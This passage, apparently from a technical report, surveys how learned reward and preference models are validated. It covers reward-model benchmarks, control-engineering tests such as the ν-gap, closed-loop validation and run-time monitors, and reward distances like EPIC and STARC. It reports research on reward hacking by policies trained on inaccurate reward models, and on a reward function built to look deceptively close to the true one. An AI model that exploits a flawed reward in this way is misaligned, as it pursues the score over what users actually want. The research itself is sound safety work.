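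| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training against the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate ones. Over the first pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures cover only half a dozen reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but raise the true reward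 slowly, and Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with success.

The last two columns are more relevant to validation. A developer choosing among the trained models by their accuracy on the public dataset would have picked the one trained on that dataset, at 76.2%. That model was right only 58.7% of the time on what the policy wrote. Razin and colleagues found that models with this profile worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. This is the coverage problem again, and it suggests testing a preference model on plans that the planner itself produces. The test would have to be repeated as the planner changes, because its plans would change too.

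How much the variance matters depends on the planner. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Ruth's assistant chooses among candidate weeks in essentially the same way. A lead of 0.01 in score works as well as a lead of 1, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. But the model has to be accurate about every candidate. The one in the three-plan example ranks 99.6% of pairs correctly and still gives the worst week the highest score.

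High variance doesn't guarantee a good reward model either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own scores the most, but the reward model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

### Better predictions without better policies

Some studies measure log-likelihood, which takes into account how confident the model was in each answer as well as whether it was right. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of learning a reward model from very few questions. The methods track the model's uncertainty to select the most informative question next. The study used 12 simulated control tasks, with 68 questions for each and 3,000 held-out comparisons for testing.

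The methods differed a lot in how well they predicted the held-out answers. In one comparison, the new method typically assigned a probability of about 80% to the recorded answer, while an ensemble of networks assigned 60% and dropout assigned 46%. Zhou and Biyik then trained policies on the learned rewards. Averaged over the tasks, the policies from all the methods performed about equally well, and they matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

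One possible reason is that likelihood measures things a planner doesn't use. Doubling all of a model's scores changes its likelihood but not its top-ranked plan. Another possible reason is that the policies were trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings. Zhou and Biyik note that when the recordings are of experts, such methods may largely ignore the reward and copy the expert. Staying close to the recordings would also protect a policy from errors elsewhere. The result therefore shows that a large gain in likelihood may make no difference to the policy, not that likelihood is useless. The failure is also much milder than the one Tien and colleagues found, since none of the methods' policies did badly overall.

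### What benchmarks are good for

A reward-model benchmark is a public set of test comparisons with known answers, used to measure a model's accuracy. The main argument for benchmarks is that they save compute and work. Scoring a few thousand pairs takes little compute, while training a policy on every candidate reward model takes far more, and someone then has to evaluate the policies. A benchmark can also screen out models that have learned very little. If a benchmark gives misleading results, its defenders can reply that the solution is a better benchmark.

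*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on the preferences of individual users. Each of its 2,830 items has a question from a real user, a list of what that user wanted from an answer, and two answers written by a language model, one that follows the list and one that deliberately avoids it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but for personal fit they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. It is therefore harder for a reward model to succeed by recognising generally good writing. No reward model scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas, whereas a language model that could see the user's list scored 98–99%.

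The design doesn't remove every shortcut. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used words like "the" and "of" could tell the two kinds of answer apart 61–65% of the time, not far below the accuracy of many of the reward models. But when Ma and colleagues reworded all the answers, the accuracy of the six reward models they tested barely changed.

They then checked whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They used six reward models both to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model and to train that language model with PPO. A larger language model judged the results against each user's list. The accuracies below are averages over the three subject areas. Without a reward model, the small language model scored 0.136.

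| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical, 0 when they have no overall relation, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and the downstream results was 0.26 with best of 16 and 0.37 with PPO. For two earlier personal benchmarks, it was 0.09 for both with best of 16, and 0.03 and 0.14 with PPO. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

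The numbers don't support that much. With only six models, a random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues respond to the worry about so few models by noting that they measured each accuracy on about a thousand pairs per subject, to within roughly three percentage points. But this makes the six accuracies more precise without increasing the number of models, and the third and fourth models are 0.1 points apart in any case.

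The correlations also depend heavily on one model, InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark but second in both downstream tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. A supporter of the benchmark could call it an outlier and say that the benchmark puts the other five in nearly the right order. But anyone using the benchmark for screening would have rejected this model first. Both readings fit the data, and deciding between them would take results from dozens of reward models.

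The new benchmark had a higher correlation than the earlier ones in both tests, and it ranked the most useful reward model first. This is some evidence that careful design helps, but with six models, a few changes in their ranking could change which benchmark has the highest correlation.

These tests could also be improved by checking a model's reasons. Some reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a model can easily reach the right verdict through a bad critique, because there are only two possible verdicts. It might prefer the right week for Ruth on the mistaken grounds that her dentist's appointment is cancelled, when it has only moved to Thursday. Li and colleagues use critiques written by people to train a second model, which lists the points a good critique should make and checks which of them the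 reward model covered, missed or got wrong. Reward models trained with these checks did better on all seven benchmarks they tried. A test could include the same kind of check, which might catch a model that is right for reasons that won't hold elsewhere.

Even with a perfect correlation, developers would know only which of several reward models to use, not whether the best one is safe to optimise. Ma and colleagues found that every reward model improved on the untrained language model when it only picked the best of 16 answers. When they used PPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, two of the six reward models made the language model worse. One of these was Skywork 3B, whose accuracy was 0.1 points below that of Skywork 1B, which made the language model better. No pass mark on the benchmark would have separated the reward models that helped from those that did harm,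 because the least accurate one was among the most helpful.

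## How do control engineers validate a model before designing a controller from it?

Control engineers also use models fitted to data to choose actions, and they have long known that a model can fit the data well and still lead to a bad design. A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions, such as a thermostat's rule for switching a boiler on. Engineers call the system it acts on the plant. They usually design the controller using a model of the plant, so they first need to know whether the model is good enough to design from.

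### Two models that look alike

Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, show with two small examples that comparing a model's predictions with the data can mislead. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for control-design software, combines the examples into three models:

P₁ = 100 / (s + 1)

P₂ = 100 / ((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

P₃ = 100 / (s − 1)

Each formula is a transfer function, which gives a system's output as a multiple of its input, where s means "the rate of change of". For P₁, the output y and the input u satisfy (s + 1)y = 100u, or dy/dt = −y + 100u.

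In open loop, the output has no effect on the input. With the input held at 1, P₁'s output rises smoothly towards 100 and reaches 63.2 after one second. P₂ has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, so its output reaches 61.3 after one second, but it also settles at 100. The two outputs never differ by more than about 4.5. When JuliaControl adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to P₁'s output, it is very hard to tell by eye which model produced the points.

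In closed loop, a controller measures the output and uses it to set the input. The simplest controller sets u = K(r − y), where r is the target and K is the gain. With K = 1, P₁ becomes dy/dt = −101y + 100r, which has the transfer function 100/(s + 101). It settles at 99% of the target within a few hundredths of a second. With the same controller, P₂ oscillates about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half second.

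The lags cause this because they make the controller react to an out-of-date output. Ruth makes the same mistake with a hotel shower when she turns the tap towards hot because the water is cold, and has turned it too far by the time the hot water arrives. Turning the tap more gently would help her, and lowering the controller's gain has the same effect for P₂. JuliaControl notes that a gain of 0.2 gives P₂ a stable and reasonably well-damped response. The feedback loop becomes unstable above a gain of about 0.84.

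P₃, the opposite case, has the equation dy/dt = y + 100u, so its output grows without limit under a constant input of 1. After two seconds it is 639, compared with 86 for P₁. But with a feedback gain of 1, P₃ becomes 100/(s + 99), which is almost the same as P₁'s 100/(s + 101), and it settles about as fast, at 101% of the target. An engineer who compared the models only in open loop would wrongly accept P₂ as a substitute for P₁ and wrongly reject P₃.

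### A distance that takes feedback into account

The ν-gap (or Vinnicombe metric) measures how far apart two models are for the purposes of feedback. It compares their responses to sine waves. If you replace s with iω, the size of P(iω) is the factor by which the system multiplies a wave of frequency ω, and its angle is the shift in the wave's timing. For each frequency, you calculate

|P₁(iω) − P₂(iω)| / √((1 + |P₁(iω)|²)(1 + |P₂(iω)|²))

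The largest value over all frequencies is the ν-gap, which lies between 0 and 1. P₁ and P₃ differ most at ω = 0, where one is 100 and the other −100. The formula gives 200 / (1 + 100²), or 0.020. For P₁ and P₂ it gives 0.888. (Åström and Murray print 0.98 for this pair, but their own formula gives 0.888, and so does JuliaControl's software.)

The fraction is 0.888 for fast waves, at about 66 radians per second (ten cycles per second), but only 0.0007 at 1 radian per second. A test with a constant input contains very little fast movement, so it could hardly reveal the difference between P₁ and P₂. This is another failure of coverage, because the test covered slow changes and the controller then drove the plant into fast ones.

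Engineers can use the ν-gap to guarantee stability. From a model and a controller, they calculate a margin m, also between 0 and 1. If the controller stabilises the model with margin m, it also stabilises every plant whose ν-gap from the model is smaller than m. With a gain of 1, the margin for P₁ is 0.71, so the guarantee covers P₃ but not P₂. A controller may still stabilise a plant outside its margin. With a gain of 0.2, the margin is only 0.21, but the controller works on P₂. As a rule of thumb, Vinnicombe recommended keeping the gap below 1/3.

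The full definition has another condition, which sets the distance to 1 in some cases where the formula gives a lower value. For example, if the 100 in P₁ and P₃ were 0.1, the formula would give 0.198, but feedback with a gain of 1 would be too weak to stabilise P₃.

Kerrigan (2015), in *Feedback and Time are Essential for the Optimal Control of Computing Systems*, recommends such measures for the models used by programs that schedule computer jobs. Developers were validating these models in open loop. Kerrigan warns that it is an open question whether the theory extends to systems that mix continuous change with discrete events.

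### How wrong a model may be

A good controller can tolerate large errors in a model. Åström and Murray show that the real loop is stable if the model's relative error at every frequency is below 1/|T(iω)|, where T is the closed-loop transfer function calculated from the model. This holds provided the error doesn't itself introduce an instability, as it would with P₃. At 40 radians per second, P₂ differs from P₁ by 112%. The limit at that frequency is 109% with a gain of 1 and 226% with a gain of 0.2.

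The same condition, applied to a car's cruise control, shows that the model can be wrong by 87% at the most sensitive frequency and by a factor of five for fast changes. In simulations on a 3° slope, with masses from 1,600 to 2,000 kg, three different gears and speeds from 10 to 40 metres per second, one fixed controller keeps the largest speed error between 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second. A crude model is good enough here because it is accurate where the controller's performance depends on it.

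### Trying to refute a model

These guarantees require a bound on the model's error, and the bound might be wrong too. Smith and Doyle (1989), in *Model Invalidation*, ask whether a model, together with its stated noise and a bounded error in the plant, could have produced the recorded data. If it couldn't, the data refute the model and its bounds. But no amount of data can prove them, because another experiment may still refute them.

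Suppose engineers model a plant as P₁ and claim that the model's relative error is at most 20% at any frequency and that sensor noise never exceeds 3. The real plant is P₂. They feed the plant a sine wave of size 1 at 40 radians per second. P₁ predicts an output wave of size 2.5, and the real output differs from the prediction by up to 2.8. The claim allows a difference of up to 3.5, with 0.5 from model error and 3 from noise, so this test does not refute it. With an input ten times as large, the difference is 28. The claim now allows only 8, with 5 from model error and 3 from noise, so it must be false. A wave of the same size at 1 radian per second would not have refuted the claim, because P₁ and P₂ differ by only 5% at that frequency.

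Engineers need to distinguish noise from model error because model error grows with the input, while noise doesn't, and feedback can amplify model error until the loop is unstable. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, point out that the most popular methods for fitting models to data treated all uncertainty as noise. An engineer who did this with P₂ would treat the small lag as sensor noise.

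A refuted model may still be useful. The engineers could widen the bound to 120% for fast waves, keep P₁, and choose a lower gain that tolerates the larger error.

### Validating a model with the controller running

Engineers can also collect the test data in closed loop. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) describes validation as "controller dependent" because it aims to find the model that best predicts the plant's output under a particular controller. Engineers run the real plant with its controller, simulate the same controller acting on the model, give both loops the same changing target, and compare the results.

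Residual tests examine the residuals, which are the differences between the real and simulated outputs. If the model has captured the plant's behaviour, the residuals should not correlate with the simulated loop's earlier inputs and outputs. Chance produces some correlation, so Landau and colleagues accept correlations up to 2.17/√N, where N is the number of measurements. If the model also describes the noise, the residuals should not correlate with their own past values.

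Engineers can also compare the poles, which are the values of s that make the denominator of a transfer function zero. The poles determine whether a disturbance dies out and how quickly. P₁ with a gain of 1 has a pole at −101, so disturbances shrink like e^(−101t). P₂ has a pair of poles with a positive real part, so its oscillations grow. Engineers calculate the poles of the simulated loop, estimate those of the real loop from its recorded behaviour, and check that the two sets are close. Landau and colleagues found that plotting the simulated and real outputs over time, the most obvious comparison, does not always show which of several models is better.

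They tried these tests on three pulleys joined by two very elastic belts. They first designed a controller from a model that had been fitted to open-loop data and had passed its own validation test. They then collected new data with the controller running and used four methods to fit more models. In closed loop, the open-loop model had a mean squared error of 0.0367, compared with 0.0009 to 0.0019 for the new models. Its largest correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.14 to 0.21. The poles calculated from it were far from the actual ones, while those calculated from the new models nearly matched them.

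The new models had an advantage because they were fitted to data from the same loop. The open-loop model was also good enough to produce a controller that worked. But its success on the open-loop test did not indicate how badly it would predict the closed loop. Landau and colleagues recommend fitting a model in closed loop, designing a better controller from it, collecting data with that controller, and repeating the process.

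### Checking a new controller before using it

Before engineers switch on a new controller, they would like to know whether the loop it creates will be stable. Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues (2009), in *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data*, show how to check this using experiments run with the old controller, without a model of the plant.

Suppose engineers are running the plant P₂ safely with a gain of 0.2 and want to raise the gain to 1, but they don't know the plant's formula. They vary the target in sine waves and record the response T₀ at each frequency. For this change in gain, they plot 1 + 4T₀, a complex number that traces a curve as the frequency rises. The new loop is stable only if the curve doesn't go round zero. At 41 radians per second, the output is an upside-down copy of the target wave at 31% of its size, so 1 + 4T₀ is 1 −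 1.25, or −0.25. The curve starts and ends on the positive side and goes round zero in between. The engineers now know, without trying it, that a gain of 1 would be unstable.

Dehghani and colleagues prove that measuring up to a certain frequency is enough, and that this frequency depends on how much the controller changes. They also give a quicker test, which only requires shifting the target by a fixed amount and recording where the output settles. This test can show that a new controller would be unstable, but not that it would be stable. In the example, a gain of 1 would pass the quick test because the problem appears only at high frequencies.

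Engineers of aircraft, cars and similar machines also commonly introduce a controller in stages. They first simulate both the controller and the plant, which they call model in the loop. For software in the loop, they replace the simulated controller with the actual code. For hardware in the loop, they run the code on the computer that will go into the machine, connected to a plant simulated in real time. This can reveal delays in the computer, which may be as harmful as the lags in P₂. Then they try the real machine under limited conditions, such as low speeds in good weather, before they allow more. The earlier stages may all rely on the same plant model, so an error in that model can go undetected in all of them.

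Some machines also have a run-time monitor, a simple program that checks the measurements and switches to a fallback controller if they get too close to a limit. With P₂, the controller could start with a gain of 1, and the monitor could switch to a gain of 0.2 if the output reached three times the target. A monitor is useful only if it can measure the danger and switch early enough for the fallback to recover. For example, a monitor that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground has to act while there is still room to pull up.

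### Learned world models

The problem with P₁ and P₂ also arose in research on learned world models. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named it in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In an objective mismatch, developers train a world model to predict the next state, but they want a planner that earns a high reward.

Researchers collected 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood on test data with the reward a planner earned with it. When the test data came from expert behaviour, models with higher likelihood tended to yield more reward. When the data covered the whole range of possible states, there was no clear trend. So wider coverage doesn't always make a better test. A planner that keeps the pole upright rarely needs predictions about a pole swinging wildly, but a test that covers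 every state counts those predictions too.

In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a cart model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on the validation data improved slightly. The validation score therefore could not have ruled out the worse model, although a deliberate search like this doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

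They also suggested a partial remedy, giving more weight in training to situations close to an expert's path. This helped when there was little data, but the developers have to know a good path in advance. Concentrating the weight too closely on the path made things worse, because the planner sometimes strayed from it and the model had learned too little about how to get back.

In the several years since those experiments, researchers have tried many other remedies. Wei and colleagues found 46 papers that proposed one and sorted them into four groups. One group corrects for the difference between the training data and the situations the planner reaches, for example by giving more weight to simulated sequences that are likely in the real environment. Another treats learning the model and choosing actions as a single problem of probabilistic inference. The largest group trains models to predict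 the value of each state accurately, even if they get other details wrong. A traffic model for Ruth's assistant could be wrong about which cars are on the road as long as it correctly predicted when she would arrive. The remaining group trains the model through the planner, adjusting the model so that the chosen actions earn more reward.

Prediction accuracy provides a limited guarantee. Wei and colleagues quote a theorem that bounds the gap between a policy's predicted and real returns. The bound depends on the model's average error ε, measured as a KL divergence, and on how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. Even with no departure, the bound is √2 γR_max√ε / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest possible reward per step. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100. To guarantee a prediction within 10 of the real return, ε would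 have to be below about 0.0000005.

Wei and colleagues assume that the reward function is known. The remedies make a world model more useful for earning that reward, so they can't be used to check whether the reward is the right one.

### What carries over to a preference model

Nearly all of these tests compare a prediction with a measurement of the plant's output. A thermometer may be inaccurate, but engineers can check it against a better one. Developers can calculate residuals for Ruth's travel times, sleep and answers to questions, but not for how good her week was, because nobody can measure that the way engineers measure temperature.

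Control engineers' method of refuting a model carries over in part to learned preferences. Suppose the developers claim that every score is within 0.5 of its true value and that Ruth's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If two weeks differ by 3 points in score, their true difference is at least 2, so she should prefer the lower-scoring one at most 12% of the time. If she prefers it in six out of ten such comparisons, the claim is almost certainly false, because a true claim would produce that result at most about once in 2,500 sets of ten. The result doesn't show whether the scores or the formula are wrong. The test would also miss the invitations she accepts out of embarrassment, because the model predicts those choices correctly.

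The case for testing in closed loop also applies to preference models, and is another reason to test them on the planner's own proposals. The counterpart of the ν-gap would be a distance between objectives that reflects the plans they lead to, and researchers have defined several such distances for reward functions. Regularisation, which keeps the planner close to Ruth's usual weeks, is comparable to lowering a controller's gain. The stability theorems don't apply to her, because they assume a plant that responds in proportion to its input and doesn't change over time.

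A run-time monitor for Ruth's assistant could watch for short nights, unusual spending and messages she can't take back, and make the assistant stop and ask her when it detects one. It would catch the sleepless week but miss a week of dinners she would rather have skipped, because all its readings that week would be normal.

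## How can two objectives be compared without optimising either?

The obvious way to compare a learned reward function with another is to optimise it and score the resulting policy under the other. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and object that it is slow and can mislead. The policy may do badly because the optimiser failed, or do well even though the reward function is wrong about everything except the best option. Suppose Ruth likes swimming best, then walking, then films, but the model has learned the order as swimming, films, walking. An assistant using that model correctly books swimming while the pool is open, but when the pool closes it books a film, which is her least favourite.

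Researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate the distance between two reward functions directly, much as the ν-gap measures the distance between two models of a plant.

### Why subtraction misleads

The average difference between two reward functions can be large when they rank policies identically and small when they rank them in opposite orders. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the values a lot but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Now suppose one reward function gives 1.00 for an evening at home and 0.99 for an evening in town, and another swaps these values. They never differ by more than 0.01, which only looks small because the unit is arbitrary, yet the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

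Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change the numbers without changing the ranking. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds a term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The planner gains reward when it enters a state with a high potential and loses reward when it leaves. Over a long plan, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the total reward of every plan from the same start shifts by the same amount.

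Suppose Ruth is either at home or in town each evening, R gives 1 for an evening at home and 0 for one in town, and γ is 0.9. The potential is 0 at home and 10 in town.

| Move | R | R′ | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Home to town | 0 | 9 | −0.5 |
| Town to town | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Town to home | 1 | −9 | 0.5 |

R and R′ rank Ruth's options the same way, even though R′ looks like the reward function of someone who loves going out. If she starts at home, going to town and staying there earns 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = 0 under R′, while staying at home earns 10. The returns under R are also 0 and 10. If she starts in town, every return is 10 lower under R′ than under R, so the ranking is again the same.

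The cancellation happens only over a long plan. A planner that looked only one evening ahead would compare 9 with 1 and send Ruth to town. Two reward functions that differ by shaping are therefore equivalent for a planner that looks far ahead, but may not be for one that stops after a few steps, such as the simulated racing car's planner.

Another harmless change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If a bus is late half the time, a reward of 1 for a punctual bus and 0 for a late one has the same expected value as 0.5 for either. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this S′-redistribution and relies on a theorem that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

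### EPIC

The distances in this section are computed in the same way. You convert each reward function to a canonical form, which is the same for all versions you want to count as equivalent. You then remove the scale and measure how far apart the results are.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), due to Gleave and colleagues, uses the canonical form

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

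where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. In the example, the average reward for a move under R′ is 5 from home, −5 from town and 0 overall. The canonical reward for going from home to town is then 9 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = −0.5. R gives the same value, as it does for the other three moves.

The last step calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into the Pearson distance:

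D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. R and R′ have a distance of 0. Without the canonical form, their distance would have been 0.90. The two reward functions that never differed by more than 0.01 have a distance of 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of optimising R_B when the true reward function is R_A:

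regret ≤ 16K‖R_A‖D / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖ measures the size of the rewards, and K is the largest ratio between how often either optimal policy makes a transition and how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution. With four equally covered moves, K is at most 4. If K is 4, ‖R_A‖ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 640D. To guarantee a regret below 1, which is a tenth of the range of returns in the example, the distance D would have to be under about 0.0016.

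In practice, reward functions at much larger distances have produced good policies. Gleave and colleagues used a simulated maze in which a point must get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions by four methods and added one, called Mirage, that they designed to get a misleadingly small distance. Mirage is correct everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table shows distances from the true reward, calculated from random movement and from a mixture of random and expert movement. Returns closer to zero are better.

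| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

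The distances also predicted which policies would do well after the researchers moved the wall. But random movement rarely reached the spot where Mirage's reward is wrong, so Mirage's measured distance from the true reward was smaller than that of any learned reward function.

The same thing happens with Ruth's ordinary, crowded and sleepless weeks. When a planner makes a single choice among whole weeks, there is no shaping to remove, so the Pearson distance is enough. The distance between the faulty model's scores and the true values is 0.065 when each kind of week is weighted by how common it is in the data. It is 0.71 when each kind counts equally, which is about what unrelated scores would give, so using a distance still requires good coverage of the different kinds of week.

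In a simpler task, calculating EPIC distances between a set of hand-written reward functions was faster than searching directly for the closest equivalent version of each one. Gleave and colleagues calculated the distances in under two hours, and a rougher estimate took 17 seconds, while the direct search took 31 hours.

### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form averages rewards over pairs of states drawn independently, so it includes moves that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written reward function may assign this move a sensible value, but a learned one was trained on nothing like it, so its output is close to arbitrary.

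DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) draws the next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The last term can still include an impossible move from S′ to S″, but the two states are usually close together.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a task in which an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. A policy trained on one learned reward function did at least as well as a policy trained on the true one. EPIC put that reward function at a distance of 0.69 from the truth, and DARD put it at 0.03. In a task with a robot arm, EPIC wrongly put a preference model whose policy earned 33 slightly closer to the truth than a regression model whose policy earned 82. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances, 0.064 for the preference model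 and 0.050 for the regression model, give little indication that one policy earned less than half as much as the other.

In most cases, the distances barely changed when the researchers replaced the true dynamics with a learned model. But with expert movements of the robot arm, errors in the learned model made the reward functions look more alike than they were. The developers of Ruth's assistant would probably use its world model in place of the true dynamics, so a fault in the world model could hide a fault in the objective. DARD is also sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as they often do for a robot that moves in very small steps.

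### STARC and its two bounds

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes redistribution, and this can make opposite objectives look alike. Suppose Ruth's bus is late half the time whatever she does. One reward function gives 0.5 for an evening at home and −0.5 for one in town, plus 10 if the bus is on time and −10 if it is late. The other has the same bus rewards but gives −0.5 for home and 0.5 for town. The two functions rank Ruth's only choice in opposite order, but most of the variation in reward comes from the bus, so their correlation is 0.995 and their distance is 0.05 under both EPIC and DARD.

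STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances whose canonical form c removes both shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues then divide c(R) by its size, using some norm n, and measure the distance between the results with a metric m:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)))

(If c(R) is zero everywhere, they leave it as it is.) One choice of c, called VAL, is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

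where S′ is drawn from the states that a can lead to, and V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This measures how much better it is to take action a now and then follow the fixed policy than to follow it from the start. In the bus example the luck averages out, leaving 0.5 and −0.5 with opposite signs, and the distance takes its largest possible value.

To state the guarantee, let W be the most that a planner could lose under R₁ by switching from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ scores at least as highly, as a share of the whole range of returns:

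W = max [J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)] / [max J₁ − min J₁], over all pairs with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁)

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d satisfies L·d ≤ W ≤ U·d, where W is the worst-case loss under R₁ from switching to a policy that scores at least as high under R₂, and L and U are positive constants that don't depend on the two reward functions. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small loss. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, at least one such switch would cause a large loss. EPIC has no such lower bound, since it can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank every policy identically. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from a STARC distance only by constant factors.

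The constants depend on the environment, and the theorems assume finitely many states and actions. A distance of 0 means the rankings are identical, but whether 0.1 is safe depends on U, which nobody has calculated for anything like Ruth's week.

Skalse and colleagues tested how the distances perform on average by correlating each one with regret across 49,152 pairs of reward functions, in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated regret using only the optimal policies of the two reward functions, so the experiment doesn't test W itself.

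| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| No canonical form | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, sums of absolute values | 0.873 |
| VAL without removing the scale | 0.146 |

Every row except the fifth uses squared differences. With the same norm and metric, VAL did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations. But the norm can matter as much as the canonical form. A variant of DARD with a better norm reached 0.861, and one variant of EPIC fell to 0.052.

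The estimates were much rougher for a simulated robot arm, where the states are continuous and the researchers had to rely on sampling. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward function with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order is right, so the estimates could be used to rank candidates, but a developer who saw only the 0.90 could not tell that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

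### When most transitions are missing

Records of real behaviour contain only a small part of the possible transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of a starting square and a next square, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of these moves. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study what happens when the rewards for the unrecorded transitions are unknown.

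In one experiment, random shaping was added 1,000 times to a reward function with eight states, and EPIC's canonical value for one transition was calculated each time. The value should have stayed the same. Its standard deviation was 0 with all transitions available, 2.84 with about 33% missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing, although the unshaped reward was 1. When transitions are missing, EPIC's averages no longer cover matching sets of states, so the shaping potentials don't cancel.

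Their alternative, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds terms to cancel what is left:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s′ and s, and S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂. S₃ contains all recorded starting states, and S₄ the states that follow them. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the relative error from leftover shaping: M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward. The comparison somewhat overstates SRRD's advantage because they divide each error by an upper bound that grows with the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has twice as many terms as DARD, which could account for the whole difference between those two.

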